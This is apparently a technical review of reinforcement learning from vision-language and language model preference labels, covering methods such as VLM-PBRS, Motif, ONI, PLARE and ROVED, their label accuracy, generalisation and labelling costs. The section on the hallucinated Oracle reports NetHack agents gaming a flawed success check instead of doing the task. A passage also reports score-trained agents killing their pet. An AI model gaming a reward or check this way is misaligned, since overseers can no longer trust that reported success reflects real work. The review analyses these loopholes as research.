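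VLM-PBRS learns the potential from comparisons, much as RL-VLM-F learns its reward. It maps the scores to a range from 0 to 0.9, just below the true reward of 1 for success, so that finishing the task is always worthwhile. Earlier work proved that the guarantee also holds for a potential that changes during training. The guarantee does not depend on comparisons, so the similarity between two embeddings could also serve as the potential.

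This protection requires a true reward for success. Without one, every policy from the same starting point would have the same return, −Φ(s₀), and the agent would have no goal. In a simulator, a few lines of code can check whether a door has reached its target position, but with a real robot, someone has to provide a sensor or watch the attempts. VLM-PBRS therefore solves an easier problem than RL-VLM-F, which is meant for tasks without any reward.

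### Training results with small VLMs

Müller and Kudenko compared four rewards, with five runs each: the true reward for success, a hand-written dense reward, VLM-PBRS, and RL-VLM-F's learned reward added to the true one. They measured each agent by its true discounted return.

On two Meta-World tasks, pressing a button and opening a window, all VLM-PBRS runs approached the best policy within the first 200,000 steps. On the button task, they did so faster than agents with the hand-written reward. In the simulated kitchen, they learned more slowly and less reliably, but still faster than with the true reward alone. The RL-VLM-F version did about as well on the window and microwave tasks, but it interfered with learning on the button, burner and light switch tasks.

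In the audit, Ovis2's labels for the drawer and door tasks were no better than chance. VLM-PBRS still did slightly better on these tasks than the true reward alone, while the RL-VLM-F version did worse. This is the clearest evidence that shaping protects the agent from a bad labeller.

The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how long the agent takes to find it. A misleading potential can push the agent towards worse actions for much of its training, and an agent with a limited number of steps may never find the best policy.

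### How accurate the labels need to be

To find the accuracy at which shaping starts to help, Müller and Kudenko replaced the VLM with a program that labels door images correctly and then reverses a fixed share of the labels at random. They trained 20 agents at each accuracy level, four times as many as in their main experiments.

Agents learned faster than with chance-level labels when at least 60% of the labels were correct, and higher accuracy led to faster learning. When accuracy was below 50%, the potential was higher for a closed door than for an open one. These agents tended to do worse at first than agents trained on the true reward alone, but later overtook them, even when every label was wrong.

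The researchers suggest that any shaping may make exploration more efficient. The discount factor is one possible reason. An agent that stays in a state with potential Φ receives (γ − 1)Φ at each step, which is −0.009 for a potential of 0.9 and γ = 0.99. This small penalty for standing still applies everywhere and may push an untrained agent to try something else.

An accuracy of 60% is low compared with what RIME needed. At the default rate of 20 labels every 4,000 steps, an agent collects about 5,000 labels over a million steps. With 40% random errors, these are equivalent to only 200 error-free labels under the formula. That may be enough to indicate roughly which way the door should move, which is all the agent needs if the true reward defines the goal. In a separate test with real VLM labels, 5 labels per batch gave the worst results on four tasks, but 10, 20 and 40 gave similar results.

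The threshold comes from one task with random errors, so it doesn't directly apply to a VLM. On the window task, Ovis2's overall accuracy was only 54.7%, but most of its errors came from position bias and cancelled out, and all five agents learned quickly. A designer who measured only overall accuracy would have wrongly rejected Ovis2.

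## Generalisation to new states, fixed datasets and real robots

A reward model fitted only to correct labels can still score situations wrongly if they don't appear in any of its labelled pairs. An untrained robot arm rarely moves a drawer more than a centimetre or two, so the reward model learns little more from the first comparisons than how to tell a closed drawer from a slightly open one. Once the agent has learned to pull, the same model has to score drawers that are half or fully open.

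Training makes this worse because it steers the agent towards whatever scores highest, including states that the reward model overrates. Suppose that 1,000 unfamiliar states are equally good, and that the model's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent learns to seek the highest-scoring state, which the model will typically overrate by about 0.32. An audit of randomly chosen states would show typical errors of only 0.1.

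### Motif with fewer and less varied recordings

A designer who labels everything in advance can reduce the problem by recording varied behaviour. In the Motif experiments, Klissarov and colleagues tested how much variety the reward model needed by removing pairs from the full set of 500,000 and retraining the model on the rest. In one series, they discarded every pair that included a moment from an episode with a game score above a limit, which they lowered in steps from 1,300 points to 400. In the other, they cut the best and worst episodes, from 5% at each end up to 35%.

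They then trained agents on the new reward together with the game's own. Performance dropped only slightly as they lowered the limit to 700 points or raised the cut to 25% at each end, which left about 100,000 pairs. With a limit of 400 points or a cut of 35%, only a few tens of thousands of pairs remained, and performance collapsed.

The reward model evidently didn't need recordings of excellent play. Motif's agents sometimes scored twice as high as the agents in the recordings, probably because messages such as "You kill the newt!" also appear in mediocre games.

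It is less clear whether the collapse came from too few pairs or too little variety, since every cut reduced both. Cutting 35% at each end keeps 30% of the episodes, and both moments of a random pair come from those episodes only about 9% of the time, which leaves roughly 45,000 pairs. A random sample of 45,000 pairs from the full set would have distinguished between the two explanations.

### Labelling the agent's own experience

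The alternative is to keep labelling as the agent improves. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues did this in NetHack with a system called ONI, which needs no recordings (*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, 2024). While the agent plays, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 does the labelling on a separate computer. It is far slower than the game and typically covers at most 0.04% of the observations, so the system sends it the newest messages first. The reward model gets only a few updates at a time until 25,000 labels have arrived, which keeps it from memorising the first ones.

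In the best version of ONI, the labeller judges whether a single message is helpful, rather than comparing messages, and a network learns to predict the answer. Agents trained this way matched Motif on three of four tasks and fell somewhat short on the fourth, finding the Oracle. A version that learned from comparisons did no better. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the early part of the game has too few different messages for finer distinctions to matter.

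One of their tests shows how much the reward network generalises. They kept only 1% of the labels, about 8,000 of the roughly 810,000 that a full run produces, and compared the network with a lookup table that gives no reward for unlabelled messages. Agents using the table did much worse than with all the labels, while those using the network did about as well as before. Motif collapsed with several times as many labelled pairs, which suggests that losing variety hurt it more than losing labels. This evidence is indirect, because a yes-or-no label and a comparison carry different information.

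The choice of messages to compare also matters. When Zheng and colleagues removed duplicates before drawing pairs for the comparison version, the agents failed to learn. The list stopped growing at about 70,000 different messages, so each message appeared in only about one pair in 35,000. The reward for the blank message, which the agent sees constantly, may therefore have been based on very few comparisons. The version with yes-or-no labels also skipped duplicates but worked, perhaps because a single label is enough to set a message's reward.

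### Counts, history and labelling in advance

In NetHack, advance labelling and continuous labelling worked about equally well when the reward was divided by the number of times a message had appeared, but the timing made a large difference without this division. Klissarov and colleagues removed it in their 2024 experiments because such counts are hard to define in many environments. To discourage repetition without counts, they had the language model compare two sequences of observations rather than two single observations, with a prompt telling it to avoid sequences that repeated themselves.

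This worked about as well as counting, but only when labelling continued during training and the reward depended on recent history. When the researchers labelled only in advance, performance collapsed, probably because the policy drifted away from the labelled behaviour. A reward based only on the current observation did just as badly. Such a reward is the same the first time a door opens and the hundredth, so the agent can keep collecting it.

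Motif's counts explain why it could do without continuous labelling. If a message has reward *r*, the most an agent can earn from it in one episode is

$$r\left(1+\frac{1}{2^3}+\frac{1}{3^3}+\dots\right) \approx 1.2\,r.$$

The agent gains almost nothing by repeating a message, no matter how much the reward model overrates it. Without the counts, a thousand repetitions would earn 1,000*r*.

An embedding-based reward also depended on the counts. Zheng and colleagues represented each message by the sum of its word embeddings and used its similarity to the goal sentence as the reward. This reward came close to Motif and ONI when used with counts, but its success rate without them was zero on all three tasks tested.

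The embedding failed when the goal was harder to express. Zheng and colleagues used each method to train one agent to collect gold without fighting and another to fight without collecting gold. Both goal sentences mention gold and fighting, and adding up word embeddings doesn't preserve which one to avoid, so the two agents trained with the embedding behaved almost identically. ONI's two agents behaved differently from each other, as intended. However, ONI's prompt contained four example messages with the correct label for each goal, while the embedding method used only the goal sentence.

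Continuous labelling also depends on a labeller that understands the new situations. Klissarov and colleagues compared the learned reward with an agent's estimates of future return in three of the domains they tested. The match improved as the agent became more skilled, so the labels did not favour beginner's play. But the labeller failed on a version of Wordle in which the colours had new meanings. Its rewards correlated very poorly with the true value of each position until the researchers added hints about the new rules to the prompt.

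### The hallucinated Oracle

A learned reward can also lead to unintended behaviour when another part of the reward has a flaw. Agents trained on both Motif's reward and the Oracle task's own reward learned to hallucinate the Oracle instead of finding it. They succeeded about 30% of the time but almost never left the first level, although the real Oracle is more than five levels down. They survived for thousands of turns until they found a yellow mould to eat, and then stayed near another monster without attacking it until it took on the Oracle's appearance.

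The flaw was in the environment's reward, which depends only on whether a nearby character looks like the Oracle. Agents trained on that reward alone did not exploit the flaw because they lacked the skills. Agents learned those skills from Motif's reward, which encouraged fighting and survival. It probably encouraged eating corpses too, since two of its published top-ranked messages are prompts about whether to eat one. These are reasonable preferences for a NetHack player, so the result can be explained without label error.

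Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that each reward leads to acceptable behaviour alone but their sum does not. The term describes how the agent found the loophole, but a better check for success is enough to close it. When they counted a success only if the agent was not hallucinating, agents trained on both rewards still solved the task, though less often.

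The reworded prompt that also removed the behaviour asked for the "obvious effect" of each message and for comments on uncertainty. It also asked which message showed improvement, where the original prompt had asked about progress. The rewording left the loophole open, so it worked by luck, and a designer could not have predicted its effect from the wording.

The loophole also makes success on this task a poor measure of label quality. Agents trained on labels from the largest Llama 2 model succeeded more often than those trained on labels from the two smaller ones, but they may simply have been better at hallucinating. Motif's lead over ONI on this task may have the same explanation.

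In another case, the language model's labels counteracted a flaw in the game's reward. Players start with a pet, and killing it earns points. Agents trained on the score killed their pet in 99.4% of games. Agents trained only on Motif's reward did so in about 33%, though this varied widely between runs, and they still scored higher.

### Learning from fixed datasets

Trial and error is slow and sometimes dangerous on a real robot, so designers often use offline reinforcement learning, which trains the agent on existing recordings. This removes part of the problem of new states, because the reward model scores only recorded steps and the labelled pairs can come from the same recordings. The agent cannot explore new states that the reward model overrates, although it can still learn to prefer overrated states in the recordings.

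Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback*, adapted RL-VLM-F to this setting. A reward model fitted to a VLM's comparisons scores every recorded step, and an algorithm called implicit Q-learning trains the policy. The policy imitates the recorded actions, but each action *a* in state *s* has the weight

$$e^{\beta\,[Q(s,a)-V(s)]},$$

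where *Q* is the expected return after the action, *V* is the value of the state and β sets how selective the policy is. With β = 3, an action that is 0.5 better than expected has 20 times the weight of one that is 0.5 worse. If every step has the same reward, the weights are nearly equal and the method becomes little more than imitation.

The researchers tested this on four simulated tasks, with recordings of random actions, of a partly trained agent and of an expert. The labels came from Gemini 1.0 Pro and were left over from the original RL-VLM-F experiments, so the reward model also had to carry over to another agent's behaviour. With random actions, the results over three runs were:

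| Task | True reward | VLM comparisons | CLIP similarity | Same reward everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer, success | 99% | 91% | 0% | 19% |
| Soccer, success | 30% | 23% | 15% | 11% |
| CartPole, return | −94 | −213 | −2,672 | −2,538 |
| Straightening a rope, return | 20.9 | 16.7 | 13.7 | 8.7 |

With expert recordings, all four rewards gave a success rate of at least 99% on the drawer task, because copying the expert was enough. With the partly trained agent's recordings, the success rate was 85% using the VLM's comparisons and 84% using a constant reward. Offline results are therefore weak evidence of a reward's quality unless the recordings are poor enough for plain imitation to fail.

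The method often did better with recordings of random actions than with recordings of the partly trained agent, and Venkataraman and colleagues suspect this is because the random actions covered more states. This fits the Motif results, where the variety of the data mattered more than the skill of the agent that produced it.

They also replaced the VLM's labels with correct ones and then reversed some of them. In one version, the chance of reversal was higher the more similar the two states were. On the drawer task, the success rates were:

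| Recordings | 25% reversed | 50% reversed | 75% reversed | Mostly similar pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 99% | 51% | 0% | 0% |
| Partly trained agent | 52% | 16% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert | 99% | 99% | 92% | 96% |

Venkataraman and colleagues describe the system as robust to 25% wrong labels. That holds for most of their settings, but on the drawer task with recordings from a partly trained agent, success fell from 95% with the true reward to 52%. With expert recordings, agents opened the drawer 92% of the time even when three quarters of the labels were wrong, which again shows that good recordings can hide a bad reward.

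When half the labels are wrong, they carry no information about the drawer, yet agents trained on random actions still succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 19% for a constant reward. A reward model fitted to noise must have favoured an open drawer in some runs by chance, so small differences between methods in such tests may also be due to chance.

Errors on similar pairs were harmless in some tasks and disastrous in others. An arm moving at random seldom shifts the drawer, so most pairs are probably similar and a large share of labels would be wrong. Without each task's overall error rate, these results cannot show whether errors on similar pairs do more harm than random errors.

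### PLARE: learning a policy without a reward model

A reward model adds its own errors to those of the labeller. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* presents a method, PLARE, that leaves it out and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. For each segment, it adds up the log-probabilities that the policy π gives to the recorded actions:

$$S = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1}+e^{\lambda S_2}}.$$

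The designer chooses the constants α and λ. With λ = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model with log-probabilities in place of rewards. For example, suppose that α, γ and λ are all 1 and each segment has two steps. If the policy gives each action in the first segment a probability of 0.5 and each action in the second 0.25, then *P* = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8. If the labeller prefers the first segment, training makes that segment's actions more likely.

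Without a reward model, PLARE learns only from the segments in labelled pairs, whereas a reward model could score every recorded step. A wrong label also affects the policy directly, making bad actions more likely.

The simulated tests used 10,000 comparisons by Gemini for each of four Meta-World tasks. About half of the 2,500 recorded attempts per task had succeeded. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over four runs and taken from the best stretch of training.

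| Method | Drawer | Sweeping | Sliding a plate | Door | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 61.5 | 49.3 | 39.1 | 57.5 | 51.9 |
| RoboCLIP | 69.0 | 50.0 | 33.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 |
| CLIP similarity | 63.0 | 62.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 59.5 |
| RL-VLM-F | 67.4 | 65.1 | 49.0 | 65.2 | 61.7 |
| PLARE | 84.9 | 65.5 | 58.7 | 70.9 | 70.0 |
| PLARE's method with correct labels | 87.0 | 84.0 | 57.0 | 85.0 | 78.3 |

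RL-VLM-F and PLARE used the same labels, so most of the gap between them comes from their learning methods. The researchers acknowledge that RL-VLM-F's reward model may need more tuning for fixed datasets. CLIP scored almost as high as RL-VLM-F, but imitation alone reached 52%, which left less room for a better reward to improve the result.

About 30% of Gemini's labels were wrong on every task except sliding the plate, where 19% were. Success was only 2 points lower than with correct labels on the drawer task, but 14 points lower on the door and almost 19 points lower on sweeping. As in the experiments with deliberately corrupted labels, the error rate alone did not predict how much success fell.

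PLARE uses dropout to guard against wrong labels. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, which makes individual labels harder to memorise. The researchers tried shares of 10%, 25%, 40% and 50%. The best was 25% on two tasks and 40% on the other two, but the differences were mostly a few points and within the variation between runs. They did not report a run without dropout, so its benefit is uncertain. With 25% on every task, PLARE would still have averaged 68.7%, so choosing the share separately for each task explains little of its lead.

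Discarding ties helped on all four tasks. The gain was largest for sliding the plate, where Gemini labelled 36% of pairs as ties. The success rate on that task rose from 51.1% to 56.3%.

The researchers also tested the methods on a real Sawyer robot arm, which had to lift a banana from a plate and open a drawer. They steered the arm with a keyboard to record 100 attempts, about 60% of which succeeded, and collected 1,000 comparisons. A person judged ten trials per method. PLARE succeeded most often, RL-VLM-F also learned both tasks, and CLIP's reward failed completely. Ten trials are too few to show with confidence that PLARE is better than RL-VLM-F unless the gap is very large. CLIP may have been given the wrong instruction, because the published goal sentence for the real drawer is "the door of the safe is opened".

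### A robot that helps people dress

Venkataraman and colleagues chose a harder task, in which a robot pulls one sleeve of a garment up to a person's shoulder. They used 485 attempts, including failures, recorded in an earlier study with human participants and totalling 26,158 steps. GPT-4o compared 4,000 pairs of images. Both the reward model and the policy used point clouds, which are sets of 3D points measured by a depth camera.

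They tested the policy on a manikin and on a second robot arm standing in for a human one, with three garments and five trials for each. They compared it with DP3, which imitates the recorded actions. On the manikin, whose arm is shaped much like a person's, both policies covered about 90% of the arm. On the robot arm, the policy trained with the learned reward covered 83% and DP3 covered 32%, because DP3 kept moving forward instead of following the forearm and the garment got stuck.

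This is good evidence that the whole system can work with an arm unlike those in its recordings. It is weaker evidence that the VLM's labels help, because DP3 uses a different learning algorithm as well as no reward. Training the system's own algorithm with a constant reward, as in the simulated tests, would have shown how much the labels contributed.

GPT-4o also made mistakes that a designer could find only by looking at its answers. It sometimes failed to notice that the robot was holding the garment and assumed the person was already dressed. Once it described a hanger that wasn't there. Early in an attempt, the cloth had often moved too little for GPT-4o to judge progress. To avoid pairs that looked almost the same, the researchers compared only images at least a set number of steps apart.

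### What a simulator provides that a robot lacks

In simulation, Wang and colleagues could make the robot arm transparent with a rendering setting. They suggest that software could paint over the arm in real images, but this adds another source of error. In the dressing task, hiding the robot would also hide whether it is holding the garment.

The simulator also gave their policies the exact positions of objects. A short list of positions can't describe cloth, and even a few chosen points on a sleeve are hard to track reliably. The dressing system therefore had to learn from point clouds, after separating the garment from the arm. The experiment still began with the garment already in the gripper and assumed the person would keep still.

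RL-VLM-F assumes that success is visible in an image or a sequence of images. A photograph of a sleeve doesn't show how hard the robot is pulling on it, so a labeller could prefer an attempt that hurts the person being dressed. In the dressing trials, a separate rule stopped the robot if the force exceeded 7 newtons.

Choosing the best saved policy also takes longer without a simulator, because each candidate needs its own trials on the robot, with a person to judge them.

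## What the labels cost in queries, time and money

Environment steps in a simulator take little time or money, so labelling can become the main use of both. The total depends on the number of queries, how long each one takes and the price of the model that answers them.

### Query budgets

The table compares the labelling schedules of four systems. One is ROVED (Ghosh and colleagues), in which an embedding model labels most pairs and a stronger labeller labels some of the rest.

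| System and task | Labels per round | Steps between rounds | Cap on labels | Steps needed to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-VLM-F: drawer, soccer, sweeping | 40 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 2,000,000 |
| RL-VLM-F: rope, water | 100 | 5,000 | 12,000 | 600,000 |
| RL-VLM-F: CartPole | 50 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| RL-VLM-F: cloth | 50 | 1,000 | 500 | 10,000 |
| VLM-PBRS | 20 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 4,000,000 |
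| ROVED, all labels | 128 | 3,000 | 30,000 | about 700,000 |
| ROVED, stronger labeller only | up to 32 | 3,000 | varies by task | varies by task |
| Motif | all in advance | none | 500,000 | none |

In RL-VLM-F, an agent that trains for one million steps collects 10,000 labels, half the cap of 20,000. Müller and Kudenko kept the same cap, but their agents collected only about 5,000.

Motif uses far more labels than a single RL-VLM-F agent, but it can reuse them for any number of training runs, whereas RL-VLM-F collects new ones for each agent. Wang and colleagues trained five RL-VLM-F agents on each of seven tasks. If all 35 had reached their label caps, they would have needed 472,500 labels, almost as many as Motif. Motif also did nearly as well with about 100,000 labelled pairs as with its full set.

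### Hours of labelling

Ghosh and colleagues report 5 seconds per query for Gemini 1.5 Pro. At that rate, 20,000 queries sent one after another take 28 hours. RL-VLM-F makes two calls per label, so if the 5 seconds cover only one call, the total is 56 hours.

An embedding takes far less time, but the program needs one for every step. Zhang and colleagues measured 5 milliseconds per image for CLIP. At that speed, embedding the two million steps in which RL-VLM-F reaches its cap takes 2.8 hours. One answer from the VLM takes 1,000 times as long as one embedding, but the VLM answers only one query for every 100 steps, so labelling a whole run takes ten times as long as embedding it.

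The small reward model scores the steps. The VLM would take 116 days to score two million steps directly, at 5 seconds each.

The small network also adds computation, because the program rescores the agent's whole memory after each refit. In Müller and Kudenko's settings, the memory holds 200,000 steps and the program refits the network every 4,000. Over a million steps, the network scores images about 45 million times, while an embedding model with fixed encoders would score each of the million images once. The four-layer network Müller and Kudenko used for Meta-World takes much less computation to run than CLIP, but rescoring still takes time, and the program has to keep the images. That may be why they gave agents with a fixed reward a memory five times as large.

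The 28-hour estimate also applies only if the queries run one at a time. The 40 pairs in a round don't depend on one another, so a program can send them all at once. If the provider allows this and every answer still takes 5 seconds, 500 rounds take 42 minutes. Embeddings can run in batches too, so the ratio between the two methods' running times depends heavily on the hardware and on the provider's limits.

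When the agent also has another reward, the program can skip most of the embeddings. By default, Zhang and colleagues computed their similarity reward once every 25 steps and relied on the hand-written reward in between. A run of two million steps then requires embedding 80,000 images, which takes less than seven minutes. Agents that received the similarity reward every 50 steps ended with a slightly lower reward.

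### Prices in late 2026

Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and count each image as a fixed number of tokens. Google Cloud counts 258 tokens per image for its Live API, a service for real-time conversation. If the same figure applies to RL-VLM-F, its first call sends about 600 tokens, 516 of them for the two images. If the VLM writes an analysis of 200 tokens, the second call sends about 360 more and gets back a single number. Each label then takes roughly 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, so 20,000 labels take roughly 20 million input tokens and 4 million output tokens.

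The next table uses Google Cloud's list prices from the end of November 2026. Google bills a model's internal reasoning as output, so the last column adds 2,000 reasoning tokens per label.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | 20,000 labels | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 / $2.50 | $16 | $116 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until 31 December 2026 | $0.75 / $3.75 | $30 | $180 |
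| Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 1 January 2027 | $1.50 / $7.50 | $60 | $360 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3.00 / $15.00 | $120 | $720 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, from 1 December 2026 | $4.00 / $20.00 | $160 | $960 |

The amount of reasoning affects the cost more than the choice between neighbouring models does. Image size has a smaller effect. At 1,120 tokens per image, the figure Google uses for one of its image-generating models, the labels would cost about $10 more with Flash-Lite and $103 more with Neon.

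At the minimum-wage rate estimated for the 2017 Atari experiments ($36 for 5,500 comparisons), 20,000 human comparisons would cost about $130. That is slightly more than Gemini 4 Neon costs without reasoning and eight times as much as Flash-Lite. An expensive VLM therefore saves little money over minimum-wage labour, though it can run overnight.

Labelling in advance is cheaper still, because Google charges half price for requests sent as a batch. Batching suits a method like Motif, where no agent is waiting for the answers. If a pair of game messages takes 400 tokens of input and 200 of output, labelling all 500,000 of Motif's pairs with Flash-Lite would cost about $155.

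The best models now seem affordable for training one agent. The 5,000 labels that Müller and Kudenko collected per run would cost about $30 from Gemini 4 Neon without reasoning. They call the best models prohibitively expensive for repeated queries, and they used small open models that run on a single graphics processor. Cost is a bigger problem for researchers, who train many agents to compare methods. The 472,500 labels for all of RL-VLM-F's runs would cost about $380 from Flash-Lite and $2,800 from Neon.

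Neon costs 7.5 times as much as Flash-Lite in this example, and whether it is worth the extra money depends on the errors each model makes. If errors are random, a label with error rate *e* gives as much information as (1 − 2*e*)² error-free labels. If Neon had a 10% error rate, Flash-Lite would give more information per dollar as long as its own error rate stayed below about 35%. These error rates are hypothetical, and the calculation doesn't apply to systematic errors.

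### Fewer labels per round

The simplest way to save time and money is to request fewer labels. On four Meta-World tasks, VLM-PBRS agents learned about equally well with 10, 20 or 40 labels per round, and only 5 was too few. Over a million steps, 10 labels per round add up to about 2,500, and 40 to about 10,000. Müller and Kudenko chose 20 per round, half the number used in RL-VLM-F.

According to their results, 10 queries per round would also have worked. At 5 seconds per query, cutting the number from 40 to 10 would reduce the labelling time from 14 hours to 3.5.

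Applying this result to RL-VLM-F is risky because its agents have no true reward for success to make up for a poor reward model. Also, on two of the four tasks, opening a drawer and opening a door, the VLM's labels were no better than chance, so more labels could hardly have helped. The evidence that 10 labels are as good as 40 therefore comes mainly from the button and window tasks.

### ROVED: embeddings first, a stronger labeller for some pairs

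ROVED, published in March 2026, saves queries by using embeddings for the easier part of the work. The embedding model is LIV, the version of CLIP with further training on kitchen videos. The stronger labeller can be a person or a VLM. Training starts with 1,000 random steps, 5,000 steps of exploration for novelty and 250 comparisons from the stronger labeller. Every 3,000 steps, the program then does the following:

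1. It draws 128 pairs of 50-step segments from the agent's memory. For each segment, it adds up the similarity between every image and the goal sentence, and it labels the segment with the higher total as the better one.
2. It runs the labels through RIME's filter, which keeps some, reverses others and sets the rest aside.
3. It sends up to 32 of the pairs set aside to the stronger labeller, until the budget runs out.
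4. It trains the reward model on both kinds of label, and uses the stronger labeller's answers to adjust the embeddings.

For the last step, Ghosh and colleagues leave LIV's encoders unchanged and add a small trainable network on top of each. These networks learn from the stronger labeller's comparisons through the usual cross-entropy loss, with similarities in place of rewards. They also learn from a second loss that needs no labels. Let *z*ₜ be the adjusted embedding of the image at step *t*, and *a*ₜ the action the agent took. A further small network *f* tries to work out the action from the images before and after it, and the loss is

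$$L = \left\| f(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t \right\|^2.$$

When the gripper moves two centimetres to the left, *f* can recover this action only if the two embeddings differ in a way that reflects the movement.

The filter sends the stronger labeller pairs on which the reward model and the embedding disagree, although the researchers describe these pairs as uncertain. With the threshold of 2.85 from the earlier RIME example, a pair is sent only if the reward model gives the embedding's label a probability between 0.1% and about 6%. As in RIME, pairs that the reward model scores almost equally normally pass the filter, so ROVED accepts the embedding's label for them without querying the stronger labeller.

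### How many queries ROVED saved

Ghosh and colleagues compared ROVED with PEBBLE, which gets all its labels from the stronger labeller, on eight Meta-World tasks with five runs each. On most tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE's success rate with 50% fewer queries. The reduction was 63.5% for pressing a button, 66.6% for sweeping and 80% for opening a drawer. SURF and another method designed to need fewer labels did worse than ROVED on every task when given the same number of labels.

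The labeller in these runs, which was not a VLM, was probably a program that used the true reward. One of PEBBLE's settings used 25,000 labels per run, and a person would take about 140 hours to label five such runs at 4 seconds per answer. If the labeller did use the true reward, its labels were error-free, and a saving of 80% may not carry over to a labeller that makes mistakes.

With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the stronger labeller, ROVED matched or beat RL-VLM-F on a few tasks with 10,000 queries instead of 20,000. This is the result most relevant to AI-labelled comparisons. Running the 10,000 saved queries in sequence would take 14 hours, but they would cost only $8 at the Flash-Lite price above, or $60 for Neon. Some of this saving might also be possible without embeddings, since VLM-PBRS agents performed almost as well with half as many labels.

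ROVED's adjusted embeddings can also help with a related task. The researchers reused embeddings adjusted on opening a door for opening a drawer, and embeddings adjusted on closing a window for opening one. In the better case, ROVED then matched PEBBLE's 25,000 queries with 2,500, a saving of 90%, and it saved at least 75% throughout. These figures seem to count only the queries for the second task. If the first task had also taken 2,500, the total would be 5,000, so the full benefit appears only when one set of embeddings is used for several tasks.

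### Which parts of ROVED matter

Agents trained on similarity scores alone, from either LIV or a newer embedding model called DecisionNCE, had no meaningful success. ROVED worked with either model on the sweeping task, and did slightly better with DecisionNCE.

Ghosh and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time:

- **No adjustment of the embeddings:** success rose at first and then fell.
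- **No action-prediction loss:** success again rose and then fell. The stronger labeller's answers cover only the clumsy behaviour of early training, and the embeddings adjusted to them did not cope well with a more skilled agent.
- **Random choice of pairs for the stronger labeller:** agents did worse than with the full method, but could still beat PEBBLE with the same number of queries.

The first two results show that mixing the two sources can gradually undo what the agent has learned. This can happen because the embedding model keeps labelling, and making errors, after the budget for the stronger labeller has run out, and a designer who stopped training early would not see it.

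The last result suggests that careful selection accounts for only part of the saving. With random selection, ROVED still has thousands of free labels from the embeddings, and these improve as the stronger labeller answers more queries.

### PrefVLM is not independent evidence

A year earlier, *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) described PrefVLM, a method in which people check some of an embedding model's labels. It is almost certainly an earlier version of ROVED. The two papers have the same five authors, and the methods use the same trainable networks, action-prediction loss, filter settings, 250 initial comparisons and total of 30,000 labels. PrefVLM's five test tasks are all among ROVED's eight. The clearest difference in procedure is that the stronger labeller receives up to 5% of each batch in PrefVLM and up to 25% in ROVED.

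PrefVLM's results therefore should not count as a second confirmation, but they do show how much the saving depends on the comparison. PrefVLM matched PEBBLE with 1,000 labels instead of 2,000 on all five tasks, including the drawer task, where ROVED later saved 80%. The savings probably differ because the 2026 experiments used larger budgets. Ghosh and colleagues first looked for the smallest number of labels with which PEBBLE succeeded more than half the time, then set a budget for each task according to its difficulty. The percentage of labels saved may be different at another level of success.

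For PrefVLM, Ghosh and colleagues also trained a reward model only on comparisons ordered by LIV's embedding similarity scores, with no human answers. The agents failed, and adding the filter did not help much. Wang and colleagues did not test this combination, among others. The result suggests that turning similarity scores into comparisons is not enough to make them work on manipulation tasks.

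A discrepancy between two labelling formulas weakens that evidence a little. The one printed in *Preference VLM* marks the segment with the lower similarity as preferred, while ROVED's marks the one with the higher. This is probably a misprint, but if the 2025 program contained the same mistake, that alone would have made the agents fail.

### Easy pairs or hard pairs

ROVED and SPEAR save queries in nearly opposite ways. SPEAR requests labels for pairs that the VLM can probably tell apart, while ROVED requests them for pairs on which its two cheaper judges disagree.

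The better choice depends on the labeller. A program with the true reward labels every pair correctly, so it makes sense to send it the most disputed ones. A VLM makes more mistakes on pairs that look alike, so if the disputed pairs tend to look alike, ROVED would be asking the VLM about the pairs it labels least reliably. Comparing the VLM's error rate on the pairs ROVED selects with its error rate on random pairs would test this.
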